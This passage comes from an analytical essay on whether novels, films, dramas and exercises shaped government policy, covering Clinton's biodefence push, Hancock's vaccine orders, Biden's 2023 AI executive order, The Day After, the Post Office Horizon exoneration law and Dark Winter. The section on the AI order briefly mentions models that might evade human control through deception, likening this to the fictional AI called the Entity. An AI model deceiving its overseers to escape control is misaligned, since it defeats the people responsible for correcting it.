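Clinton gave his own account to two *New York Times* reporters in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). He began with terrorist attacks, including those in Tokyo and Oklahoma City, and the size of the Soviet weapons programmes, and mentioned novels only after that. He said Preston's sources had "seemed fairly credible to me". The next day, in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), he joked that Lederberg's panel had given him experts to cite, so nobody would think he was "just reading too many novels late at night". Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, believed that Clinton had made up his mind before the panel met. If so, the meeting served partly to give respectable support to a view the novel had helped form.

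The stockpiled antibiotics and vaccines for known diseases would have done little against the virus in Preston's novel. The research programme fits the plot better. Clinton told the reporters that terrorists might hire a scientist to alter anthrax so that existing treatments failed, and he hoped genome research would let doctors identify the change and adapt the vaccine. But Venter, who had recommended the novel and whose business was gene sequencing, had argued for more spending on sequencing at the April meeting. The emphasis on genetics may have come from Venter rather than from the novel.

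The president's enthusiasm had critics at the time. *Science-Fiction Policy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) quoted the government virologist C. J. Peters on the fictional virus: "No way in hell it would work". The article argued that the money would save more lives if spent on common diseases such as tuberculosis, which killed about three million people in 1997. Paul Pillar, then deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought the focus on chemical and biological attacks took money and attention from measures against terrorism in general. He recalled that emergency exercises always involved such weapons and never ordinary bombs. In August 1998 al-Qaeda killed 224 people at two US embassies with ordinary bombs. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, showed that the biological danger was real, but they caused nothing like the novel's epidemic.

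Clarke's exercise and the repeated official claim that an attack was a matter of "when", not "if", came close to being securitizing moves. The Cabinet and Congress largely accepted them, but most of what they approved was ordinary public spending on medicines, research and disease surveillance. The main exception was the experts' advice to study engineered pathogens that nobody was known to have turned into weapons. Federal research rules did not then allow such studies.

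Later accounts often give the novel a larger role. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates the administration's whole biodefence drive from Clinton's reading of it. A Time magazine history of the stockpile quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of" reading the book. Crenshaw's claim is plausible, since Clinton had been asking officials about the plot for weeks, but crediting the novel with the whole programme goes too far. The novel probably made Clinton more insistent and brought the spending forward, but Lederberg and his allies had settled most of the content beforehand.

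### Contagion and Britain's vaccine orders

*Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 film, follows a deadly virus around the world and ends with the distribution of a vaccine. Its scientific adviser, the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin, said its makers hoped the film would help prevent a real pandemic. On 3 February 2021, when Britain was vaccinating faster than the European Union, an interviewer on LBC radio asked Hancock about the film.

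BBC News reported Hancock's answer in *Covid* (2021). He said the film had shown him that the greatest stress comes after scientists make a vaccine, when people argue over who should get it first. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult to have two doses, and had asked early for clinical advice on the order of priority, which he published in August or September 2020. He added that the film was not his "primary" source of advice. Iacobucci, in *Sixty seconds on . . . Contagion*, a short item in the *BMJ*, reports a more specific claim, that Hancock insisted on 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine when the alternative was 30 million.

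Two days before Hancock told this story, Sky News had quoted a former adviser to his department, who said that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film" while vaccines were being bought. ITV News' *Covid* (2021) repeats another remark by the adviser, that Hancock had from the start expected a global scramble for any vaccine. The adviser's account suggests that Hancock cited the film in 2020, rather than only thinking of it when a radio presenter asked. But the adviser was anonymous and spoke after the vaccines had succeeded.

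Hancock later gave the public inquiry into the pandemic a much longer account. In *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock*, Hancock (2025) said that he set the goal of a vaccine within a year on 28 January 2020. That day, his officials had told him that 820,000 people in Britain might die in a reasonable worst case. Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, said a vaccine normally took five to ten years but that a team at Oxford could switch from its work on Ebola to the new virus. Hancock's account of those weeks does not mention *Contagion*. He also gave a separate reason for buying enough vaccine for everyone: tests after the first wave showed that few people had antibodies, so only mass vaccination would work.

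He was also interested in vaccine supply before the pandemic. In 2019 he asked the Treasury for £200 million to bring vaccine manufacturing to Britain.

Other people had more control over the contracts than Hancock did. The business department formally led the buying, and Hancock was one of three ministers on the board that made the decisions. According to Katy Balls in *The Spectator*, Hancock passed a draft of the first AstraZeneca contract to Downing Street, where the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the prime minister's aides noticed that it did not secure supply. They proposed paying almost all the manufacturing costs in return for guaranteed doses from a British plant. An official told Balls that Vallance "was responsible for that Oxford deal".

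Part of Britain's lead also came from work that no minister had ordered. In Civil Service World's *We were at a disadvantage in terms of buying power*, Kate Bingham, who chaired the government's Vaccine Taskforce, says that companies voluntarily began scaling up production of the Oxford vaccine in February 2020, three months before the agreement with AstraZeneca. A member of the Oxford team told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025) that the scientists had no regular contact with ministers. They had one brief video call with Hancock in April 2020, in which he offered to help find protective equipment for the trial clinic because they could not buy any. Anyone in government that spring could have learned from the shortage of masks and gowns that countries compete for scarce supplies.

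The government also ordered several vaccines because most candidates might fail. That reasoning differs from the lesson Hancock took from the film. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) put the expected cost of the contracts signed by then at £2.9 billion, and by February 2021 Britain had secured 407 million doses.

Even so, his story is credible on a narrow point. The film's ending fits the two lessons he said he took from it, which were the need for enough doses for every adult and for an early list of priorities. He also seems to have pushed harder than most of his colleagues. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, recalls that for much of 2020 many in government did not expect a vaccine and considered Hancock absurdly optimistic. *Contagion* may have made the risk of a scramble vivid to him and given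 him a quick way to explain it in meetings. A note or email from spring 2020 in which he used the film to argue for a larger order would make the case much stronger.

### Mission: Impossible and Biden's executive order on AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press account of how he came to sign it, was published that day. It reports that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president had not been worried about AI beforehand, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

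Reed said that the film gave Biden more reasons for concern, not that it led to the order. His wording implies that Biden was already concerned. The timing supports that reading, because the White House had been working on AI policy since well before the film opened on 12 July 2023.

*The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed from the week of the signing, describes that work. The White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. In spring 2023 Reed met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up. They warned him that AI tools would soon be able to exploit software flaws instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. In May the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gave them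 a month to suggest rules for their industry. In July it announced voluntary commitments from AI companies, including outside testing of their systems before release.

Biden himself discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, and his science advisers and his Cabinet each devoted two meetings to it. Reed also chaired a White House meeting on AI scheduled three times a week. The profile draws on two long interviews with Reed about the order's origins but never mentions the film.

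The order's content also suggests that the meetings influenced it. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry, to require developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That was probably more than any model released by then had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Companies with models above the threshold had to share their safety test results and say how they were protecting the models from theft. Other parts of the order covered safety standards, the labelling of AI-generated content, privacy, workers' rights and discrimination in housing.

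A small part of the order resembles the film. Its definition of the most powerful models covered those that might evade human control through deception, which is roughly what the Entity does. It also covered models that might help with making biological weapons or with cyberattacks, and researchers had been warning about all three dangers for years. The Entity also imitates a character's voice, and Reed said voice cloning had alarmed the president. But when Reed described the technology to the Associated Press, he used the three-second figure he had heard from Harris's group in the spring. He also said that the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made biological weapons. Much of the order dealt with watermarks and housing discrimination, which suggests that the government was not preparing for something like the Entity.

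President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement rested on presidential authority, so he could end it without a vote in Congress. Clinton's medical stockpile, which Congress had funded, was still in use when Covid arrived in 2020. A leader alarmed by a story can issue a directive quickly, but the policy may not outlast the leader unless other people come to support it for their own reasons.

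### Why aides tell these stories and headlines improve them

Two days after the Associated Press story, *Fortune* ran an article by Hagy and Jones (2023), *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, which said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Its only evidence was Reed's sentence, which it quoted in full. It also acknowledged that the order had been months in the making and that nobody had said when Biden saw the film. To get from the quotation to the headline, a reader has to ignore the word "if" and assume that more worry led to the signature. ITV News also used "inspired" in its headline about Hancock, although he had ranked the film below his other sources. *MIT Technology Review* had used the word about Clinton in 1998, but qualified it with "at least in part".

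Editors are drawn to the story of a president watching a Tom Cruise film because anyone can follow it, and they see little news in a meeting held three times a week for months.

Aides and ministers have their own reasons to cite fiction. The Associated Press article portrays Biden as curious about AI and willing to give it a lot of time, including a final review of the order that ran 70 minutes instead of the scheduled 30. A story about his weekend viewing fits that portrait. It also makes a technical order easier to picture, and colleagues said Biden valued Reed for putting policy into everyday language. Donna Shalala, Clinton's health secretary, similarly opened a February 1999 article about the new stockpile with the novel *The Cobra Event*.

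Bush argues that Hancock could hardly say he had understood the need for a vaccine better than his colleagues, including the prime minister, without damaging his own party. Crediting a popular film let him explain why he had been right without criticising them. Bush does not think this makes the story untrue, only that Hancock would have had reason to tell it whether or not it was true. The New European reported that when people asked why a health secretary was taking advice from Hollywood, Hancock told another programme that he had consulted numerous sources. Clinton had anticipated the same criticism in 1999, when he joked about novels in front of an audience of scientists and pointed to his experts.

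### How the three cases compare

The evidence that fiction influenced policy is best for *The Cobra Event*. Before announcing his main decisions, Clinton gave the book to officials, asked them whether its events could happen and put a similar question to experts. Reagan had done much the same after *WarGames*. Reagan's question seems to have started the work on his directive, whereas Clinton was already worried and had access to Lederberg's proposals. Real events could also explain Clinton's decisions, more so than in the other cases, so the novel's separate effect is hard to measure.

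Hancock's policy matches the story most closely, but the evidence that the story influenced him depends on what he and one unnamed adviser said afterwards. The plausible effect is also smaller, because it is limited to the size of an order and the timing of a priority list. Scientists, companies and Downing Street were already building the programme.

Biden's case is the weakest. The film came too late to have put AI on his agenda, and Reed, the only witness to its effect on him, made a modest remark that others exaggerated. The film may have added to Biden's sense of urgency in the last weeks of drafting, but neither Reed's remark nor the profile identifies anything in the order that changed because of it.

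## Television dramas that reached millions: The Day After and Mr Bates vs The Post Office

*WarGames* and *The Cobra Event* each affected policy mainly through one person in office. A television drama can also affect policy by reaching so many voters that politicians feel they have to respond. *The Day After*, which the US network ABC showed on 20 November 1983, depicted a nuclear war as people in Kansas and Missouri would experience it. It drew the largest audience of any television film up to then, but hardly changed what Americans wanted their government to do about nuclear weapons.

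In early January 2024, the British channel ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about sub-postmasters, the independent operators who run most British post offices. Courts had convicted hundreds of them on evidence from a faulty computer system called Horizon. Within days, the prime minister promised a law to clear them, and Parliament passed it that May.

### A nuclear war in Kansas

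Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for *The Day After* when he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about an accident at a nuclear power plant. The characters in *The Day After* include a surgeon, a farming family planning a wedding and an airman from a missile silo. After the nuclear attack, the surviving farmers scoff at government advice to scrape off the irradiated topsoil and start planting again. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) is the fullest history of the film's reception.

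The film-makers turned down help from the Pentagon because it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Officials therefore did not shape this story, although they had shaped *The Cobra Event*. ABC called the film apolitical, but none of the sources the screenwriter listed supported the Reagan administration's suggestion that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

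Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would halt both superpowers' arms build-up, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties across the country. One boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared the film would have that effect, and the evangelical leader Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. The controversy drew tens of millions more viewers than ABC had expected. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put it at more than 80 million. By either estimate, at least a third of the population watched.

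### More thought about nuclear war, the same views on policy

The network had announced the date well in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast. Crossen and colleagues conducted random national telephone surveys that evening. They found no major change in views on armaments or nuclear war, and no new antinuclear movement. The only unexpected result was a rise in support for Reagan, which is common for presidents in a crisis. However, surveys from a single evening can capture only first reactions.

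Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive it. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity probably had an effect of its own. Because the study had no group that had escaped the publicity, it is hard to say how much the film added.

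The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also found that people thought about nuclear war more after watching, especially less-educated viewers. Reading newspaper articles about it or discussing it with others had a similar effect. Viewers became more pessimistic about medical care, food supplies and the chance of rebuilding the country, but their policy preferences did not change.

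Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed these results with those of many other studies. More than a dozen reports found no effect on policy preferences, with samples ranging from the whole nation to a single classroom and interviews held from minutes to months after the broadcast. Views on arms control, defence spending and the government's handling of war and peace did not change. The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

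Fiske gives several reasons. People take their political preferences mostly from their social groups and lifelong values, which a single programme rarely alters. The film also did not address policy. And 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, which left little room for support to grow, though this does not explain why views on defence spending also stayed the same. The timing may have mattered too. Survey data in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) show that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

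The film also did not turn many viewers into activists. According to Fiske, antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly because they often thought about nuclear war and believed that citizens could help prevent it. *The Day After* encouraged viewers to think about nuclear war but gave them no way to act. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers became less confident in their own political efforts, although they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. The drop in confidence is uncertain, because most studies in Fiske's review found no change. Some viewers telephoned antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information.

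### The claim about the 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Admirers of *The Day After* sometimes give it part of the credit. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) claims the film helped shift US Cold War strategy, and cites David Craig's book *Apocalypse Television*, whose subtitle says the film helped end the Cold War. But in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) Craig conceded that the film had caused only "a nominal shift in public opinion". If it contributed to the treaty, it most likely did so through its effect on Reagan himself.

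Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that day that the film was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). People who credit the film with the treaty usually quote those words. The same entry describes his reaction as "one of our having to do all we can to have a deterrent", and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. Overpeck reports that Reagan, in his memoirs, linked the film to his wish to speed up research on missile defence, a programme he had announced in March 1983. He also went ahead with stationing Pershing II missiles in Europe, which the freeze campaigners opposed.

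The treaty's central idea also predated the film. On 3 November 1983, Kevin Hopkins sent Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese a memo titled *The Day After* (Hopkins 1983), enclosing a draft address for the president to give just before the broadcast. In the draft, Reagan would have reminded viewers that the United States had already proposed eliminating longer-range INF missiles from Europe and that the Soviets had refused. The two governments did not return to arms talks for more than a year after the broadcast. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his willingness to accept such a deal explains the treaty much better than the film does.

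Other frightening events that autumn could have affected Reagan. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. The film may have strengthened his dislike of nuclear weapons, but nothing in his diary indicates that it changed his policy.

The administration used the film to defend that policy. Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, advised conservatives not to attack ABC or quibble about the dialogue and plot. He called the film "a remarkable opportunity" to argue for deterrence and negotiated reductions instead of a freeze. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that US policy had been based on that view for decades.

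Hopkins did concede in a draft newspaper article that the film settled whether anyone could win a nuclear war, and he wrote that defence advocates should move on. If his colleagues agreed, the film made it harder to tell Americans that they could survive a nuclear war in a ditch, as a Pentagon official had suggested two years earlier. That would be a modest effect on what officials could plausibly say, and a staff member's draft is weak evidence for it.

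### What Britain already knew about Horizon

Much of the story in *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* had been public for years. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024), a briefing for the House of Lords, sets out the history. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting and stock system, into its branches in 1999. Errors in the system made money appear to be missing, and the standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls. The Post Office denied that the software was at fault. It prosecuted more than 700 people between 2000 and 2014, using the right of any company in England and Wales to bring a private prosecution. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and several killed themselves.

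*Computer Weekly* reported the sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. That year, campaigners led by Alan Bates, the former sub-postmaster of the title, formed the Justice for Sub-postmasters Alliance. In 2013 accountants hired by the Post Office identified faults in Horizon. A group of 555 claimants, most of them postmasters, then took the Post Office to the High Court. They settled in December 2019 for £42.5 million plus costs, but had to pay £31 million of it to the company that had funded the case. Five days later the judge found that the first version of Horizon had contained bugs and errors and was not robust enough.

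The government set up an inquiry in 2020 and gave it statutory force in 2021. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. But by December 2023 the courts had cleared only 93 of the more than 900 people whose convictions were linked to Horizon. People whose convictions still stood could not use the main compensation schemes.

On 14 December 2023 the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, a group of parliamentarians and academics who advised ministers, wrote to the Lord Chancellor, Alex Chalk, that appeals were not working because the Post Office had lost or destroyed evidence and many victims no longer trusted the courts. The board thought the only viable approach was to overturn all the convictions together, and accepted that this would clear a few guilty people. On 19 December the minister for postal services, Kevin Hollinrake, told Parliament he had "already asked for legal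 advice on what more can be done".

### From legal advice to a law

ITV showed the drama about two weeks later. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to exonerate the sub-postmasters, and the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, welcomed it. In three weeks the government had gone from taking legal advice to promising something Parliament had never done. Evennett's history mentions no other development between Hollinrake's statement and Sunak's except the drama and the public attention it brought.

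The drama probably affected the speed of the decision. It did not put Horizon on the policy agenda, since an inquiry was under way and Parliament was already considering a bill on compensation, nor did it supply the remedy, which the board had proposed in December. Hollinrake's legal advice might eventually have led to the same bill, but a bill that started a few weeks later might have had to wait for the next government. Ministers introduced the bill on 13 March, and the Lords were still considering it when Sunak called a general election. They rushed through all the remaining stages on 23 May, the day before Parliament closed. *Post Office (Horizon) convictions quashed* (2024), a government press release, announced that the bill had become law on 24 May.

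The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed convictions without requiring appeals. It covered theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in post offices that used Horizon. It applied only to cases brought by the Post Office or public prosecutors in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, and excluded convictions the Court of Appeal had already considered. The Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Bill* (2024) dealt with Scottish convictions and became law in June.

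### An exceptional measure without a threat to survival

Many lawyers who sympathised with the sub-postmasters still objected to the Act. In *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, the constitutional scholar Stephen Tierney (2024) argues that Parliament overstepped its role by reversing criminal verdicts for the first time. Parliament has the legal power to do so, but he thinks independent courts should judge individual cases. A later Parliament could cite the precedent to acquit a less deserving group. In Parallel Parliament's *Lord Burnett of Maldon debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, the former Lord Chief Justice calls the bill unprecedented since the constitutional settlement of the late 17th century.

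Tierney also thinks the Act treated people unequally. It cleared people whose cases the miscarriage-of-justice review body had refused to send to the Court of Appeal, but not people whose cases it had sent there and who had lost. A critic quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Post Office victims not exonerated ‘being punished for efficiency and courage’* said 13 people were left out.

Tierney instead proposed mass appeals in which prosecutors would offer no evidence and the attorney general would act for people who had died or did not want to take part. Sue Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told MPs it was "simply not factually correct" that the courts could not cope with the numbers.

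Supporters of the Act replied that Parliament had overturned judicial decisions before. Robert Craig (2024), in *The constitutional implications of legislating to exonerate the Post Office sub-postmasters*, cites the War Damage Act 1965, which reversed a ruling that the government owed an oil company compensation. Tierney answers that such laws change the effects of a ruling, whereas the 2024 Act nullified the verdicts themselves. Chalk's defence, reported in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “split” on Post Office exoneration bill, Chalk acknowledges*, was more practical. He argues that a miscarriage of justice on such a scale is itself an affront to the rule of law, and points to the number of convictions, the lost evidence and the passage of time.

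Chalk's argument for acting quickly is persuasive, since many victims were old or ill and would never have appealed. But it does not justify excluding people who had already lost in the Court of Appeal. Ministers left them out because they respected that court, while overriding the verdicts of every lower court. Parliament also had little time to consider such points. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *6th Report* (2024) on the bill came out on the day the bill became law.

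The Act was an extraordinary measure in securitization scholars' sense of the term, because ordinary politics would not allow Parliament to cancel verdicts. Chalk called it "an exceptional response to an exceptional situation". Ministers justified the exception by the scale of a past injustice, and nobody claimed that the survival of the country or of any other community was at stake. An extraordinary measure therefore does not by itself prove that securitization has taken place. Unlike most emergency measures, the Act freed people from a penalty instead of giving the state new powers over them, so few people had anything to lose from it.

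### Why the outcomes differed

The victims in *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* were real people, many of them still waiting for compensation. A High Court judgment supported their account, so a politician could not easily dismiss the drama as propaganda. *The Day After* was easier to dismiss. Overpeck describes a television report on two families who watched it. The couple who favoured deterrence called it propaganda to stop Americans defending themselves, while the couple who favoured a nuclear freeze thought it would make people less complacent.

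Having a remedy ready helped the sub-postmasters, but the freeze campaigners had one too, and most of the public supported it. The freeze was harder to enact because it needed the agreement of the Soviet Union and of Reagan, who opposed it, whereas Parliament could quash the convictions on its own authority.

An approaching election makes politicians more responsive to a drama when nearly everyone wants the same thing. This mattered in Britain, where an election was due by January 2025 and neither main party wanted to seem indifferent to the victims. The government, the opposition and the Post Office itself all supported exoneration, and the remaining critics mostly objected to the method. Reagan also faced an election less than a year after *The Day After*, but the freeze had determined opponents, and he was on their side.

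### Dramas about harms that have not happened

Like *The Day After*, a drama about a future catastrophe usually has no living victims and no facts established by a court. The opinion studies suggest that such a drama can make a danger vivid and keep people thinking about it for a few weeks, but that viewers will mostly interpret it as supporting the policies they already prefer. Governments can do this too, as Hopkins and Shultz did. Two cases show a tendency at most, and a drama could still have a large effect if it alarmed an influential official.

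The attention a drama attracts is likely to be most useful to campaigners who already have a proposal that one government can adopt alone while the policy window is open. A drama about an AI system that wipes out humanity would be hard to use this way if the remedy required an agreement between rival states. A drama about named people already harmed by a faulty automated system would be much closer to *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* and might lead to a law sooner. But the law would probably address the harm in the story and might do little about the risk of extinction.

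A real event can change how people see a story after its release. *The China Syndrome*, the film that gave Stoddard his idea, was about a fictional nuclear accident. Two weeks after it opened in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the film became linked to the protests against nuclear power that followed.

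## Films, scenarios and exercises made to change policy

Advocates and experts sometimes make dramas to get a government to act. They can choose the audience and propose a remedy, which commercial studios rarely do. Four examples are Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States; *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about killer drones; *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race to build superhuman AI; and *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary. Only Dark Winter has a plausible link to a large government programme, and other causes of that programme probably mattered more.

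### Dark Winter

The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense and three other organisations staged the exercise Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, they wanted to shock influential people with a realistic scenario for which the country was unprepared. The players acted as the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma as himself. Their table was lit like a stage, and several dozen people from public health and national security watched from the dark.

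The script of *Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, begins with Iraqi troops moving towards Kuwait. The players expected to discuss that crisis, but learned that doctors had found smallpox in Oklahoma City. Over three sessions that covered two weeks of the invented epidemic, the organisers gave them briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and mock television reports. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. The players decided to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts and health workers, but by the last session there were 16,000 reported cases and no vaccine left. When they asked what would happen next, Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, estimated 3 million infections and 1 million deaths.

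Those totals depended heavily on the organisers' assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. If an attack infects 3,000 people, that rate produces 30,000 cases in the second generation of the disease, 300,000 in the third and 3 million in the fourth. At a rate of three, the fourth generation would have 81,000 cases. Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, reports that the organisers based their rate on 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and assumed that a fifth of Americans were still immune.

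Several specialists thought the rate far too high. Michael Lane had run the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he said that patients had rarely infected more than two or three people, because they were not infectious until symptoms appeared, and by then most were in bed. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, also put the historical average at three.

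In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), most of them CDC scientists, assumed that each infected person would infect three others. Starting from 100 infected people, they estimated that combining quarantine and vaccination could stop the outbreak within a year, after about 4,200 cases. They thought a stockpile of 40 million vaccine doses should be enough.

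The organisers had some grounds for a higher figure. Routine vaccination had ended in the United States in 1972, and in 1970 a single patient with a cough had infected 19 people in a German hospital. Testing emergency plans against a bad case is also reasonable. But the players did not know what the organisers had assumed. They read on a slide that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, so they could easily have mistaken an extreme outbreak for a normal one.

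Barrett's main objection is that Dark Winter borrowed its rate of spread from the largest of the European outbreaks, in Yugoslavia in 1972, but left out the conditions that had helped the disease to spread there. That outbreak mostly affected Kosovo, a poor region with few clinics, where as much as 30% of the population was unvaccinated. Because the exercise left these conditions out, players concentrated on vaccine supplies and a possible Iraqi attack, and heard little about the ordinary public health services that might have contained the simulated outbreak early.

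### The stockpile and the vaccination campaign

Nunn described the exercise to Congress a month later, but it attracted much more interest after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. Randall Larsen, another organiser, briefed senior officials and members of Congress almost continuously, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times. On 25 October, a few weeks after the first anthrax letters, Nunn, O'Toole and Larsen testified at a U.S. Senate hearing, published as *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2001).

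Pitt Med credits the briefing with leading the government to order new smallpox vaccine within the week. The magazine had reason to favor the briefing, since O'Toole had recently joined the university. The CDC also already had a contract for 40 million doses, which the exercise script mentions, with the first deliveries due in 2004. The briefing may have helped enlarge or speed up the purchase, and the stockpile later reached 300 million doses, but the idea of buying more vaccine predated Dark Winter.

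Its part in the vaccination programme is harder to establish. President George W. Bush announced the programme on 13 December 2002. Most of what is known about its origins comes from the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) and Rose's *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (2006), which draws on nearly 20 interviews with health officials. Both found little documentary evidence of how the White House decided. Officials consistently told Rose that the administration's concern about smallpox was tied to fears that Iraq had biological weapons. One senior CDC official said the White House had already decided on some kind of programme by early 2002, before the government's vaccine advisers took up the question.

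If Dark Winter influenced policy, it most likely did so through Cheney. He reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before an attack because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough to stop an outbreak. Something similar went wrong in the exercise. But Cheney might well have reached the same view without it, given the anthrax letters and the approaching war with Iraq. Dark Winter's script also started from suspicion of Iraq, so it may have reinforced what officials already believed.

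D. A. Henderson, one of the exercise's organisers, opposed mass vaccination because the smallpox vaccine can cause serious illness and occasionally death. He had led the global eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins center. Bush reportedly chose to vaccinate in stages partly on Henderson's advice.

The programme fell far short of its targets:

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
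| Suggested by the chairman of the government's vaccine advisers, June 2002 | Up to 20,000 |
| First phase, planned to take 30 days | About 500,000 |
| Second phase | Up to 10 million |
| Civilians actually vaccinated by the end of 2003 | About 39,000 |

Vaccination was voluntary for civilians, so the government also needed to persuade hospitals and health workers. In securitization theory's terms, they were a second audience, and most did not accept that the threat justified the risk. The health secretary estimated that about a third of hospitals planned to opt out. The Institute of Medicine gives several reasons for the low turnout. Congress did not pass a compensation plan for people injured by the vaccine until April 2003. In March, doctors reported cases of heart inflammation and three fatal heart attacks among people who had received the vaccine, although later research found no evidence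 that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attacks. The public also came to see an attack as less likely after the main fighting in Iraq ended. By the end of April, only a few hundred people a week were volunteering. *Smallpox Vaccination* (GAO, 2003) recommended new targets for the programme, but the CDC never set them, and the programme ended.

### Slaughterbots

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, produced the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The film was made for both diplomats and the online public, whereas Dark Winter was made for a few dozen people with access to power.

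*Slaughterbots* opens with an executive on a stage, presenting a palm-sized drone that can recognise a face, fly to the person's head and set off a small explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians in the US Capitol and students who have shared a political video. At the end, Stuart Russell tells viewers that the drones combine existing technologies and that there is still time to prevent such weapons.

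The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017. A UN group of government experts began a week of talks on these weapons that day, so some of the people who could negotiate a ban were in the city. Governments had been discussing the weapons in Geneva since 2014 and had agreed in 2016 to set up the expert group, so the film did not put the subject on their agenda.

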